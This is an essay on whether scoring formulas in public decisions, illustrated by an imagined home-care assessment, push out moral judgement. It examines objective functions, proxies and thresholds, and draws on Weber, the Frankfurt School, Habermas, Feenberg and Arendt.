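# Whether optimising measurable proxies displaces moral judgement in automated decisions

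## What the claim says and how an automated score is made

Public agencies, hospitals, lenders and courts use automated scores when they decide who gets care, money, credit or release before trial. A score is the number or class that a system gives to a person or a case. Designers build most of these systems to maximise or minimise some quantity that a computer can calculate. The displacement claim, made by social critics from the German sociologist Max Weber onward, is that deciding this way pushes out moral judgement about what a decision is for. Moral judgement means working out what one ought to do in a case, including which considerations count and which ends are worth pursuing. Some defenders of scoring reply that human judgement was never as good as its admirers suppose. Others reply that people still exercise judgement when they choose the formula.

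### An assessor and a funding level

In an imaginary home-care scheme, broadly similar to Australia's aged care system, an assessor visits an 84-year-old widow who lives alone and spends an hour and a half asking her about washing, dressing, cooking, falls, medicines and memory. The assessor ticks boxes on a form, and a formula turns the ticks into a score from 0 to 100. The widow scores 38. Level 3 funding starts at 40, so she gets level 2, which pays for four hours of help a week.

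The assessor thinks this is wrong. The widow can dress herself, so she earns no points for dressing, but it takes her most of the morning. She has also given up the choir, which was nearly all the company she had. The form has no question about either.

The scheme's ends are presumably that older people live at home safely and more or less as they would like to. Hours of help are a means to those ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. It distinguishes whether a choice coheres with the chooser's other attitudes from whether she has reason to make it. In its example, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button coheres with what he wants, but if some ends have value independently of anyone's desires, he presumably ought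 not to press it. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes the broader capacity as that of resolving, through reflection, what one is to do.

The assessor's complaint is of this broader kind. She thinks the formula's designers chose the wrong goal, or only part of the right one. She accepts the arithmetic and may grant that the formula does exactly what they intended.

The designers could not put "living as one would like to" into a formula, so they used a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Their proxy is admission to hospital within twelve months, and the widow's score of 38 is her predicted percentage chance of it. Their objective function, the formula whose value they want to make as low as possible, is the expected number of admissions among all applicants. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, describe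 objective functions as weighted goals and trace those of the large platform companies to the companies' business priorities. In a public scheme, the objective function reflects a ministry's priorities. The 40 is a threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes.

### From a concern to a number

To make such a score, someone at the ministry must first say what home care is for. Possible goals include safety, company, independence, rest for the family and a smaller hospital bill, and these conflict. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that writing an objective function means weighing such goals against each other or leaving some out. An omission may be careless or deliberate, and nobody can tell which from the formula alone. The result also depends on whether a goal is treated as the objective or as a constraint.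 If the ministry minimises spending and merely requires a certain level of safety, the cheapest acceptable plan will tend to be only as safe as required. If it maximises safety within a fixed budget, the same two values can produce a very different scheme.

Someone then chooses a proxy, and the choice depends largely on what data are already recorded. Hospitals, for example, record admissions but not loneliness. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that its members negotiated the definition of the problem as they worked, rarely with explicit thought about values. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who described making do with the data they had. They weighed construct validity, or how well a measure captures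 what it is said to measure, against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and ease of use elsewhere.

Participants did not weigh these evenly. They often tolerated flaws in validity, while several held predictive performance to a hard cut-off. One decided whether a project went ahead using a cut-off of 0.7 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). The participants were fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks, so the study cannot show how common this is. Guerdan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that performance comes as a single number while validity has to be argued for.

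Gathering the data also involves a less obvious decision about whose past to use to predict the widow's future. Suppose the records include a frail man who stayed out of hospital because carers visited him daily. They show no admission for him, so a formula fitted to them will treat people like him as low risk. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which examines risk prediction with large language models, therefore distinguishes between the goal of the decision, the intended target and the recorded outcome. In its healthcare, child welfare and employment settings, the intended target is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome for a person with characteristics X if nobody intervened. The records contain that outcome only for people who got no help.

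Testing the formula may not expose faults in the records either. Passi and Barocas observe that the accuracy figures look fine when the same mistakes appear in both the data used to fit the formula and the data used to test it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that agencies work through a series of questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

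Now the designers write the formula or fit it. They could write it by hand, with so many points for a fall and so many for a missed medicine, much as a tax office applies an income limit. Or they could fit it to past cases. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, shows how little remains open if they fit it. Let y be 1 if a person went into hospital and 0 if not, let p be the prediction, and let S(p, y) be the penalty for predicting p when y happens. The designers judge the formula by its average penalty. Everyone with the same answers on the form must get the same p. If a share q of them went into hospital, the average penalty for that group is

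q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

So the best p depends only on q and S. With the squared error, S(p, y) = (p − y)², the slope of this expression is 2(p − q), which is zero when p equals q. If 38 in every 100 people with the widow's answers went into hospital, the best prediction for her is 0.38, and the choir doesn't change it. (In practice the designers have to estimate q and rely on next year's applicants resembling last year's.) Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once people have settled how to grade decisions, the best decision follows mechanically. The result gives the displacement claim some support, because nothing about the individual case beyond the form can change the answer. It also shows that people make their choices when they pick S and the list of questions.

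Setting the threshold requires a judgement about harm. Suppose level 3 is right for people who would otherwise end up in hospital and wasted on the rest. If missing a person in need is r times as bad as wasting a place, expected harm is lowest when everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + r) gets level 3. A threshold of 40 per cent corresponds to r = 1.5. If the ministry thought a missed case was four times as bad as a wasted place, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and the widow's risk would be well above it.

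Whoever set the cut-off at 40 took a position on this, perhaps without noticing. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds that a cut-off of one half is well justified if the two kinds of error do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified. Since 1975, doctors have had a method for deriving the best cut-off from probabilities and patients' utilities, but the paper's search of the later literature suggests that people who set cut-offs have generally not relied on it.

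Attaching a consequence to a score is more than a formality. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts a bad outcome in the absence of intervention, and that people often read a high score as a recommendation to intervene. But the score doesn't measure what the intervention would do. Suppose level 3 would cut the widow's risk from 38 to 18 per cent, and that of a neighbour with advanced heart failure from 70 to 66. Ranking by risk puts the neighbour first, but ranking by benefit, written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), puts the widow first, because her risk falls by 20 points and the neighbour's by only 4. That paper accepts that there can be good reasons to rank by baseline risk. One might think, for instance, that the worst-off have the first claim. Data can't settle which ranking to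 use. The alternative score that Imai and colleagues propose makes the choice explicit by letting designers enter the value of each outcome under each decision, but somebody still has to decide what those values are.

The last step is the override, a person's power to replace the outcome with their own decision. The ministry may forbid it, allow it with written reasons, allow it freely, or allow it in name only. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, warns that if a system narrows the options to one suitable action and one unsuitable one, the overseer has only a pseudo-choice, so oversight becomes ineffective and it is unreasonable to hold the overseer morally responsible. A supervisor may also tell the assessor that level 2 is the optimal allocation. Laufer and colleagues caution against using "optimal" as a justification in this way, since an allocation is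 optimal only relative to the goals and limits that someone wrote down.

### Five versions of the claim

Critics have used "pushes out" to mean several things. One is replacement, in which nobody judges the case. The ticks go from the assessor's tablet to the payment office, and nobody asks what this widow ought to get. To support this version of the claim, an observer would need to follow cases from form to payment and find that nobody weighed them or could have reopened them. A high rate of automatic decisions isn't enough evidence, because some officials may have thought about a result before letting it stand.

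If officials still use their judgement when filling in the form, that would count against the claim that the score replaces it. An assessor who knows the points system can tick "needs help with dressing" to raise the widow's score past 40. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in legally complex areas officials can still influence what they enter into the system. It also cites earlier research in which discretion survived at the operational level but was hidden from view.

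Relocation means that moral judgement moves from the person handling the case to those who design or authorise the system. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) gave the original account in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describing agencies where officials had once decided cases face to face with wide discretion, then came to decide them at a screen with fixed templates. In some agencies these officials had disappeared, leaving system analysts and software designers as the key actors. Zouridis and colleagues later called the builders of these systems the new street-level bureaucrats, except that they never see an individual case.

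Evidence that judgement has been relocated is evidence against any claim that calculation abolishes it altogether. Such evidence would include design records in which somebody settled a question that assessors used to settle, such as whether slow dressing counts as needing help. Records in which nobody considered the question would count against relocation. The fieldwork of Passi and Barocas makes this a real possibility. If designers rarely think about values explicitly, they may have gained the power to decide without exercising much judgement.

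Another possibility is narrowing, in which the assessor still makes the decision but attends mainly to what is on the form. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, argues that an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention, confidence and responsibility. A fair test would give the same case notes to two randomly chosen groups of assessors, one with the score and one without, and compare the reasons they write down. It would support narrowing if the group with the score mentioned the choir less often, and count against it if both groups mentioned the choir and acted on it equally. Agreement with the score would be weak evidence of narrowing, since the score may be right.

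Redefinition goes further, because the metric becomes the goal. People at the ministry start by using low admissions as a sign that older people are living well, and end up meaning only low admissions when they say "living well". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when people or institutions adopt a simplified metric as their own value. This differs from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target, because that can happen while everyone remembers what the measure was for. We can test for redefinition by looking at what people do when they learn that the metric no longer tracks its purpose. Suppose admissions fell only because hospitals had started turning older patients away. It would be evidence for redefinition if the ministry knew this and still celebrated, and evidence against it if the ministry looked for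 a better measure.

Writers on moral deskilling hold that people who defer to automated judgements over years get less practice in moral perception and practical wisdom, and so become worse at both. Recht lists the erosion of expertise among the harms of relying on too many mechanical rules. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a narrower danger, in which people always hand over the same type of task first and lose the skill it requires. It also suggests that attention to virtue and self-reflection might turn the loss of technical skills into a gain in humanistic ones.

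There is little direct evidence for the claim. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that the literature consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. The obvious test is to take the score away from assessors who have used it for five years and see whether they handle unfamiliar cases worse than comparable colleagues who never had it. No difference would count against the claim. But the researchers would need a standard of good judgement other than the score, and experienced assessors may not agree on one.

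Different kinds of evidence bear on different versions of the claim. Social theory can describe how judgement might disappear, but not how often this happens. Philosophical argument can test whether calculation and judgement exclude each other. Formal results show, under stated assumptions, how optimising a proxy affects the goal it stands for, and measurement studies check whether a particular proxy was a good one. Neither shows what officials are thinking. Experiments can detect narrowing, and perhaps the beginnings of redefinition, but they seldom last the years that loss of skill would take. Testing for replacement and relocation requires studying deployed systems and the people who build and run them.

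## Critical theory on calculation and the choice of ends

The displacement claim is older than the computer. Max Weber (1864–1920) developed most of its vocabulary while writing about markets, courts and government offices. In 1923 the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács turned Weber's account into an indictment of capitalism. From the 1930s the philosophers of the Frankfurt School, many of them in American exile, extended the indictment to a whole way of reasoning. They called their work critical theory, meaning theory that criticises a society as well as describing it. Their successors still disagree about how much of the indictment is justified.

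### Weber on means, ends and numbers

In *Economy and Society* (published posthumously, 1921–22), Weber sorts actions by what guides the person acting. Some actions come from habit or emotion, while others are rational in one of two ways. A person's action is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) if she chooses means to ends she has thought through, based on how she expects things and other people to behave. It is value-rational (*wertrational*) if she does something because she believes it is right in itself, whatever the consequences. Suppose the home-care assessor could raise the widow's score with one false tick. She acts value-rationally if she refuses because she believes lying is wrong, and instrumentally if she refuses because an auditor might catch her.

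Weber's instrumental actor thinks about ends as well as means. Weintraub (2005) explains in *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics* that purely value-rational action has one fixed end and allows no trade-offs, whereas the instrumental actor weighs several ends against each other, taking side effects into account. Weber gives her two ways to choose between them. She can appeal to a conviction, in which case only her choice of means is instrumental, or she can rank her wants by how urgently she feels them. Neither method gives her an argument that a want is worth having.

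Critics of instrumental reason usually mean something narrower, which Weber called technique. In *Sociological Categories of Economic Action*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, he calls a question technical when someone takes the end as given and asks only for the most efficient means. An engineer choosing between iron and platinum for a machine part asks a technical question if she has plenty of both metals and compares only how well each would work. Once she considers what else people could do with the platinum, she is asking an economic question, because she is comparing ends. Weber adds that a technique can be perfectly rational even if nobody wants the result, and gives the example of using all the latest methods to manufacture ordinary air.

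By this standard, the formula that minimises hospital admissions is a technique, while the ministry's decision to spend money on preventing admissions rather than on company for lonely people is a choice between ends. So one way to state the displacement claim is that officials and ministers come to treat choices between ends as technical questions, although the arithmetic does not require them to.

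In the same chapter, Weber contrasts formal and substantive rationality. Formal rationality is the extent to which people can and do calculate in numbers. Substantive rationality is the degree to which an activity provides for a given group of people, judged by some ultimate value. Weber says there are indefinitely many such values. A socialist might judge an economy by equality, an aristocrat by how well it upholds rank, and a general by what it does for the army. Home care becomes more formally rational as soon as the ministry introduces the score. Whether it becomes more substantively rational depends on how older people fare and on whose standard one applies, and the widow, her daughter and a taxpayer may well disagree.

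Formal and substantive rationality can rise together, but they can also diverge. Weber points out that people's wants never correspond directly to the demand that enters into economic calculation. A hungry man with no money wants bread but adds nothing to demand for it, so a baker's accounts can be exact while the man starves. The widow's loneliness is missed in much the same way, because the form has no question about it. These examples show that exact calculation can miss a need, but not that more calculation generally means worse provision, which Weber didn't claim.

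Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise Weber's model of bureaucracy as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound, impersonal, meritocratic and disciplined body of public servants. The model is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture that historians can compare with real offices. Weber's explanation of why officials prize calculability runs roughly as follows. A capitalist firm plans by estimating costs and returns in advance, so it must also estimate what courts and officials will do. It cannot do this if an official's decision depends on whom he likes. General rules applied without regard to the person remove this uncertainty. So the more completely officials keep love, hatred and other incalculable feelings out of their work, the better they serve the firm. There is also a democratic motive, since citizens who detest privilege want officials to stop deciding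 from case to case.

Weber compared the superiority of bureaucracy over older kinds of administration with that of machines over hand production, and listed precision, speed, continuity and lower cost among its merits. Under the older kinds, a lord often granted or refused favours as he pleased. A bureaucrat has to apply a rule or weigh means and ends, so other people can debate the reasons for each decision. This is valuable to an applicant whose assessor dislikes her. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, also count equal treatment and efficiency as advantages, and suggest that a well-run bureaucracy can leave people freer in their private lives.

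Weber also saw drawbacks in bureaucracy. He observed that people without property want courts and officials to make up for their poor chances in life, which formal equality before the law doesn't do. In a footnote, he added that bureaucratic procedure can make it harder to handle an individual case suitably, but he didn't pursue the point. He also feared that people would be unable to escape the rules they had made, which his American translator Talcott Parsons called the "iron cage".

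More knowledge would not, in Weber's view, tell anyone what to live for. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, he takes up Tolstoy's complaint that science cannot answer the question of what we should do and how we should live. Mökander and Schroeder apply this view in a thought experiment, in which a state uses AI to optimise its tax system so as to reduce inequality. They conclude that such a system is possible. It would, however, exclude competing political values, override citizens' own sense of what they owe each other and undermine the idea that people determine their own lives. Better engineering can repair a system that doesn't work, but it offers no remedy for these troubles, which arise when the system works as intended. Mökander and Schroeder also find a benefit. Before anyone can optimise a policy, someone has to state its goal formally, and the public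 can then argue about it. (The public can do so only if it gets to see the formula.)

### Lukács on the workshop, the court and the office

Lukács (1923), in *History & Class Consciousness*, starts from the commodity because he holds that every problem of capitalist society leads back to it. He argues that when people produce mainly for sale, relations between people begin to look like properties of things, which he calls reification. A wage, for example, looks like the natural price of an hour, although it comes from an arrangement between employers and workers that they could have made differently.

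Lukács begins his account of calculation in the factory and extends it to law and administration. A manager who wants to predict output breaks a job into small operations and times each one, as the American engineer Frederick Taylor had recommended. Once there is a standard time, a worker's own pace and moods count only as sources of error. The owner also needs to predict what happens outside the factory. A judge who settles each dispute by his own sense of fairness upsets the owner's estimates, so the owner needs law that works like a machine, a point on which Lukács quotes Weber at length. Officials divide their work as the factory does, sort cases by formal features and lose touch with what the cases are about. Eventually people become spectators of a process that they can calculate but feel unable to change.

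Lukács adds to Weber's discussion of ends that each firm calculates its own part of the economy but nobody calculates the whole, as economic crises show. Careful calculation throughout a society can therefore still lead to results that nobody chose. Similarly, in public services, a hospital could meet its target for shorter stays and a ministry its target for fewer admissions while frail people go without help from either.

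Lukács's argument is weakest where it moves from the factory to the courts, because that step assumes that capitalism needs calculable law. Weber himself recorded an exception in England, the first and most highly developed capitalist country, where judges continued to reason from precedent and lawyers fought off attempts to codify the law. He thought English capitalism managed well enough partly because the cost of going to law largely denied justice to the poor. Capitalists may still generally prefer predictable law, but if they can do without it, Lukács has no argument that calculation must spread from one institution to the next, and its spread to each one needs its own historical explanation.

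According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg [György] Lukács*, Lukács saw Marxism as a self-conscious transformation of society. He thought workers could see through reification because they had to sell themselves as commodities but knew they were not things. In a 1967 preface, he criticised his own book for an "overriding subjectivism". The Frankfurt philosophers kept much of his diagnosis but lost confidence that a workers' revolution would follow.

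### Horkheimer and Adorno on reason without ends

Max Horkheimer became director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt in 1930 and took it into exile. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), which grew out of lectures at Columbia University, he contrasts two conceptions of reason. Subjective reason is the ability to find suitable means to purposes that people more or less take for granted. Objective reason, as Plato and Hegel understood it, belongs to the order of the world as well as to the mind, so that a person can use it to discover which purposes are worth having. Horkheimer thinks that subjective reason has driven out objective reason and that people have lost the ability to criticise ends as a result. In outline, his argument is this:

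1. To criticise an end, one has to give a reason against it.
2. If reasoning consists only of finding means to ends, the only possible reason against an end is that it obstructs some other end.
3. The same is true of that other end.
4. So criticism eventually stops at ends that somebody simply has, and no reason can count against those.

The argument is valid, but step 2 still leaves the critic substantial grounds for objection. The assessor can object that minimising admissions does little for older people's lives, which the ministry also claims to care about. This objection relies on the ministry's own stated purpose, so she needs no objective reason. She has no argument left if the minister says he wants low admissions and nothing else, which would make him like the Stanford Encyclopedia's madman with the button.

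In Horkheimer's history, Enlightenment philosophers attacked the church in the name of a reason that could discover how people ought to live. Their successors used the same arguments against the idea that reason could do this, which they saw as another superstition. By the 1940s, according to him, saying that justice is better than injustice had come to sound as empty as saying that an egg is better than milk. He hoped the two conceptions of reason could correct each other, and did not propose a return to the older one. He complained that Catholic thinkers of his day, who wanted to revive the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas, recommended it largely for its usefulness to society, which is itself a subjective reason.

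Even if most philosophers came to believe that nobody can reason about final ends, it wouldn't follow that parents, voters and home-care assessors stopped doing so. To show that they had, Horkheimer would need evidence about how people actually argue, and he offers mainly intellectual history and observations of American life.

*Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Horkheimer wrote with the philosopher Theodor Adorno during the war, comes closer to describing a mechanism. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that people fear what they cannot control, and that they control nature by treating unlike things as instances of the same thing. Numbers do this most thoroughly, because they make any two things comparable. Enlightened people then treat calculation as a test of what is real, and dismiss whatever they cannot calculate or use as poetry or superstition. Since people are also part of nature, they end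 up treating each other and themselves in the same way. The book's example is Homer's Odysseus, who masters the world by mastering himself, as when he has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without following them. In a chapter on the Marquis de Sade, Horkheimer and Adorno praise him for openly admitting that purely calculating reason supplies no fundamental argument against murder, a conclusion other writers had covered up.

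Horkheimer and Adorno make a substantial addition to Weber by claiming that people come to treat what they can't count as suspect. Designers may leave the widow's choir off the form only because they have no data about it. An assessor can still bring it up, and her supervisor may agree that it matters. On Horkheimer and Adorno's account, the supervisor comes to hear any mention of the choir as sentimental, and the assessor eventually stops bringing it up. That would be a strong kind of narrowing, and a researcher could look for it in case notes and meetings. Horkheimer and Adorno instead rely on readings of Homer, Kant and Sade, which can make the pattern vivid but can't show how common it is among supervisors.

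### Marcuse on technological rationality and operationalism

Herbert Marcuse, a colleague of Horkheimer's in exile, asked how calculation could come to feel reasonable to the people subject to it. In his 1941 essay *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, he describes a man driving across country. The driver picks his route from a map, signs show him where to slow down and where to stop for the view, and engineers have placed the parking space where the view is best. Nobody coerces him, but he would be foolish to ignore the instructions because following them is the best way to get there. Marcuse calls this way of thinking technological rationality. Technical efficiency becomes the standard of what counts as reasonable, so a person who objects to the arrangement looks merely impractical.

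Marcuse says that in the older individualism, a rational person judged society by standards he had worked out for himself and was prepared to oppose it, whereas under technological rationality a rational person adjusts to it. The assessor might change in a similar way. If the score predicts admissions better than she does and her payments go through faster when she follows it, following it is sensible in each case, and she may never have a case in which it is sensible to ask what the scheme is for. But Marcuse also wrote in 1941 that technology could promote liberty as well as authoritarian rule, and he expected that machines might free people from a great deal of toil.

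In the gloomier *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse adds an argument about language. The physicist Percy Bridgman had proposed in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Length, for instance, is whatever one does with a ruler. Bridgman wanted to protect physics from hidden assumptions like the one about time that Einstein had exposed. Marcuse thinks social scientists and administrators had applied the same rule, which he calls operationalism, to concepts that people need in order to criticise their society.

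Marcuse's main example comes from research at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, a factory near Chicago. A worker told an interviewer that the piece rates on his job were too low. The researchers found such statements vague, so they looked for the particular facts behind them. They learned that the man's wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the doctor's bills, so they translated his complaint into a statement that his present earnings did not cover his current obligations. Marcuse accepts that the translation may be accurate. But the worker had complained about rates that applied to everyone who did the job, while the translation concerns only him and his family. Management could deal with the translated complaint by lending him money or giving him a sympathetic hearing, without changing the rates.

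He makes a similar objection to a study of the 1952 American presidential election. To judge how democratic the election was, the researchers set aside more demanding definitions of democracy as unrealistic and took their criteria from how established elections work. Marcuse argues that investigators who take their standard from existing practice can hardly discover that the practice falls short of it.

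This is the tradition's most developed account of what the previous section called redefinition. If "living well at home" means a low admission score and nothing more, then "her score is fine but she isn't living well" is a contradiction, and the assessor can no longer state her complaint. But the argument depends on "nothing more". A researcher can define an operation for measuring something without holding that the operation exhausts its meaning, and people who ask about construct validity assume that it doesn't. Operationalism also doesn't always favour the people in charge. A campaigner who counts the days on which no carer turned up has given "neglect" an operational definition, and she has probably made things harder for the ministry. Marcuse's examples show that a translation can remove the critical part of a complaint, but not whether administrators usually translate in this way or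 whether workers keep using the old words among themselves.

### Habermas, Feenberg and the defence of the older critique

The best-known objection came from within the Frankfurt School, from Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt in the 1950s. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), he argues that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* undermines itself. If the drive to control has corrupted all reasoning, it has corrupted Horkheimer and Adorno's reasoning too, and readers have no grounds to accept their conclusions. Yet they offer reasons and expect readers to weigh them. They were aware of this difficulty, and admit in their preface to assuming that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking. A defender can say that they were only holding the Enlightenment to its own promises. That defence works, but only if people can still reason about freedom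 in a way that isn't mere calculation. Habermas therefore seems right that the critique fails if it covers all reasoning, but his objection doesn't affect the more modest claim that calculation crowds out other reasoning in particular places.

Habermas's own theory is of this more modest kind. In *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), he separates instrumental action from communicative action. A person acting instrumentally follows technical rules, and if she gets them wrong, her plan fails. People acting communicatively try to reach an understanding about what to do, and each can ask the others to justify what they propose. If one of them breaks a shared norm, her plan may still succeed, but the others can hold the breach against her. Habermas sees nothing wrong with instrumental action as such. He thinks people will always need to control nature to live, so he rejects Marcuse's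 hope for a different kind of science and technology. He objects when experts treat a question that citizens ought to settle by discussion as a technical one.

*The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) includes an example close to home care. Habermas regards the welfare state as a real advance because it gives people legal rights where they once depended on charity. But to administer those rights, officials have to separate a person's situation from her life history and redefine it as a general legal condition that a large, distant organisation can process, by then often with computers. They usually compensate her with money, which may do little for what has gone wrong in her life. The law that secures her freedom therefore also lets officials decide what her problem is. On this view, a score may help to allocate hours of care, so long as people can still argue about what the hours are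 for.

Andrew Feenberg, who studied with Marcuse, thinks Habermas conceded too much when he accepted technology as neutral within its own sphere. In *Technosystem* (2017) and earlier books, he argues that a technical problem usually has several workable solutions, so efficiency alone can't explain why engineers choose one of them. To make something useful, designers must decide which of its features matter, drawing on everyday life. Their decisions settle into what Feenberg calls a design code. Later engineers accept the code as technical good sense and forget that people once argued about it.

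One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed or injured thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century, while owners resisted stricter standards. Congress imposed some in 1852. Afterwards, engineers took a proper boiler to be one with thick walls and safety valves, and nobody thought of it as a compromise between profit and lives. Another example is Minitel, a network of home terminals that the French telephone authority introduced in the early 1980s so that people could look things up. Users found ways to send each other messages, and the network became a means of talking to strangers. In both cases, people without technical authority changed what a technical system was for.

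If Feenberg is right, both the designers and the visiting assessor exercise moral judgement, and an organised group of carers could press the ministry to add a question about how long dressing takes. The measurement would then serve an end that was previously left out. This fits the view that moral judgement is relocated better than the view that it is replaced. Feenberg's account also suggests a test that Habermas's distinction does not, which is to compare two formulas that predict equally well and ask why the ministry chose one of them.

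Feenberg doesn't think such pressure always succeeds. He takes from Marx the idea of formal bias, which is unfairness that comes from a system's design rather than from anyone's prejudice. In Marx's account, owners pay workers the market price for their labour, without cheating them, and still collect the gains. A scheme can likewise ask everyone the same questions and still systematically underserve people whose difficulty is slowness. This complicates his optimism, because the carers have to present slow dressing as a measurable item with a sensible number of points to get a hearing. They may win the points and, in doing so, help to confirm that only measurable items deserve a hearing. It is hard to say whether the carers would then have redirected the system or joined it, and I suspect Feenberg's examples would not settle the question.

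Others want to return to the concept of instrumental reason as it stood before Habermas revised it. *Rethinking the Critique of Instrumental Reason* (2006) argues that his revision seriously weakened the concept as a tool of social criticism. It holds that earlier critical theorists understood instrumental reason primarily as a distortion of the relation between language and experience, which Habermas's framework cannot reveal. The assessor's form suggests what such a distortion might be. It records that the widow dresses independently, which is true but conveys almost nothing about her mornings. If she, her daughter and the assessor all learn to describe her life in the form's categories, a free discussion among them may not recover what the form left out. Habermas relies on discussion to keep calculation within bounds, so a defect in the language of discussion would be a serious problem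 for him. But the problem arises only if people lose other ways of describing her life, and the assessor plainly hasn't, since she is the one complaining.

### How far interpretive history can take the claim

Weber set a demanding standard for establishing claims of this kind. In *Definition of Sociology* (Weber, 1994), a modern reprint of the opening of *Economy and Society*, he says that an interpretation of people's conduct may make perfect sense and still be only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis". People conceal their motives, sometimes from themselves. Two people may do the same thing for opposite reasons, and one person may have conflicting motives whose strength nobody can estimate. An assessor who accepts a score without protest, for example, may simply be afraid of her supervisor.

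Weber requires some evidence of how often people actually behave in the way described before he accepts such a hypothesis as a causal explanation. One of his examples is Gresham's law, which holds that when two coins have the same face value, people hoard the one with more valuable metal and spend the other. The reasoning is clear, and figures show that undervalued coins do disappear from circulation. He contrasts this with the historian Eduard Meyer's theory that the battle of Marathon decided the character of Western civilisation, which is also ingenious and plausible but concerns a single event. Meyer could point to how the Persians behaved in places they had conquered, but Weber considers that check unsatisfactory.

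As a claim about the fate of reason in the West, the displacement claim cannot be tested by comparison, any more than a claim about the effects of the battle of Marathon can, because there is no second modern world without calculation. It can still be illuminating in the way an ideal type is. It identifies a pattern that recurs in factories, courts and welfare offices, offers mechanisms by which officials might lose sight of ends, and provides terms for distinguishing formal from substantive success. Historical evidence can also refute claims of necessity, as the example of the English courts did for Lukács. But a ministry cannot use Weber's concepts or the Frankfurt School's readings to find out how many of its assessors have stopped asking what care is for, how much of that the score caused, or whether its own scheme fits the pattern at all.

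The smaller claims are easier to test, as Gresham's law is, because there are many offices to compare and they differ. Weber recommends comparing as many cases as possible that are alike except in the one respect under investigation. For home care, that would mean comparing districts with similar applicants, budgets and staff, only some of which use a score. The critical theorists drew their conclusions without such comparisons.

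## The argument that computers replace judgement with calculation

In the 1970s, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt contrasted judging with calculating in an essay on the Vietnam War, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum applied the contrast to his own field. Their work gave the displacement claim the form it usually takes in debates about computers. Later writers have tried to say more exactly what judgement is and how people might lose it. They have also faced the objection that a calculation has no purpose until somebody gives it one, so it is unclear how it could replace judgement.

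### Arendt on the planners of the Vietnam War

In 1971 the press published the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. In "Lying in Politics", which appeared in The New York Review of Books that November, Arendt asks how intelligent officials could have continued the war for years against the advice of their own intelligence services. Many of these officials had come from universities and think tanks, and brought game theory and systems analysis with them. Arendt calls them problem-solvers, and writes that they "did not judge, they calculated".

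In 1965 one of them, John McNaughton, listed American aims as percentages: 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 to keep South Vietnam out of Chinese hands, and 10 to give the South Vietnamese a better and freer life. Arendt finds the list refreshingly honest and suspects McNaughton only wanted to bring some order to a confused debate. But the percentages look like the weights in an objective function, and the list includes no reason why America's reputation should count for seven times as much as the lives of the people it was supposedly defending.

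Arendt's other main example is a planner who calculates that an action would probably not start a general war. She replies that he still could not choose it, even at odds of eighty to twenty against war, because of the enormity and the "incalculable quality" of the risk. A calculation can take enormity into account. Suppose success would bring benefit G and a general war would do harm L. At those odds, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if 0.8G is greater than 0.2L, so the war would have to be less than four times as bad as success would be good. A planner who worked this out would presumably reject the action, so looking only at the probability is a mistake in the calculation. "Incalculable" is the more serious objection, because it implies that nobody has a defensible figure for L. If so, a planner who enters one has made a judgement and presented it as data.

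The essay supports the displacement claim less than its best-known sentence suggests. The intelligence services used numbers too. In 1961 they estimated that local recruits made up 80 to 90 per cent of some 17,000 Viet Cong fighters, which counted against the theory that foreign communists were behind the revolt. The planners had such reports and disregarded them. Arendt also says that the problem-solvers' methods were not the root of the disaster. The Cold War ideologists came first, and they ruined their judgement without any mathematics, for instance by treating every conciliatory gesture as a second Munich. By her account, the government was fighting mainly to preserve an image of American power, so it had no real aim to constrain its calculations. The displacement claim needs calculation to come first, but officials had lost sight of ends before they started calculating.

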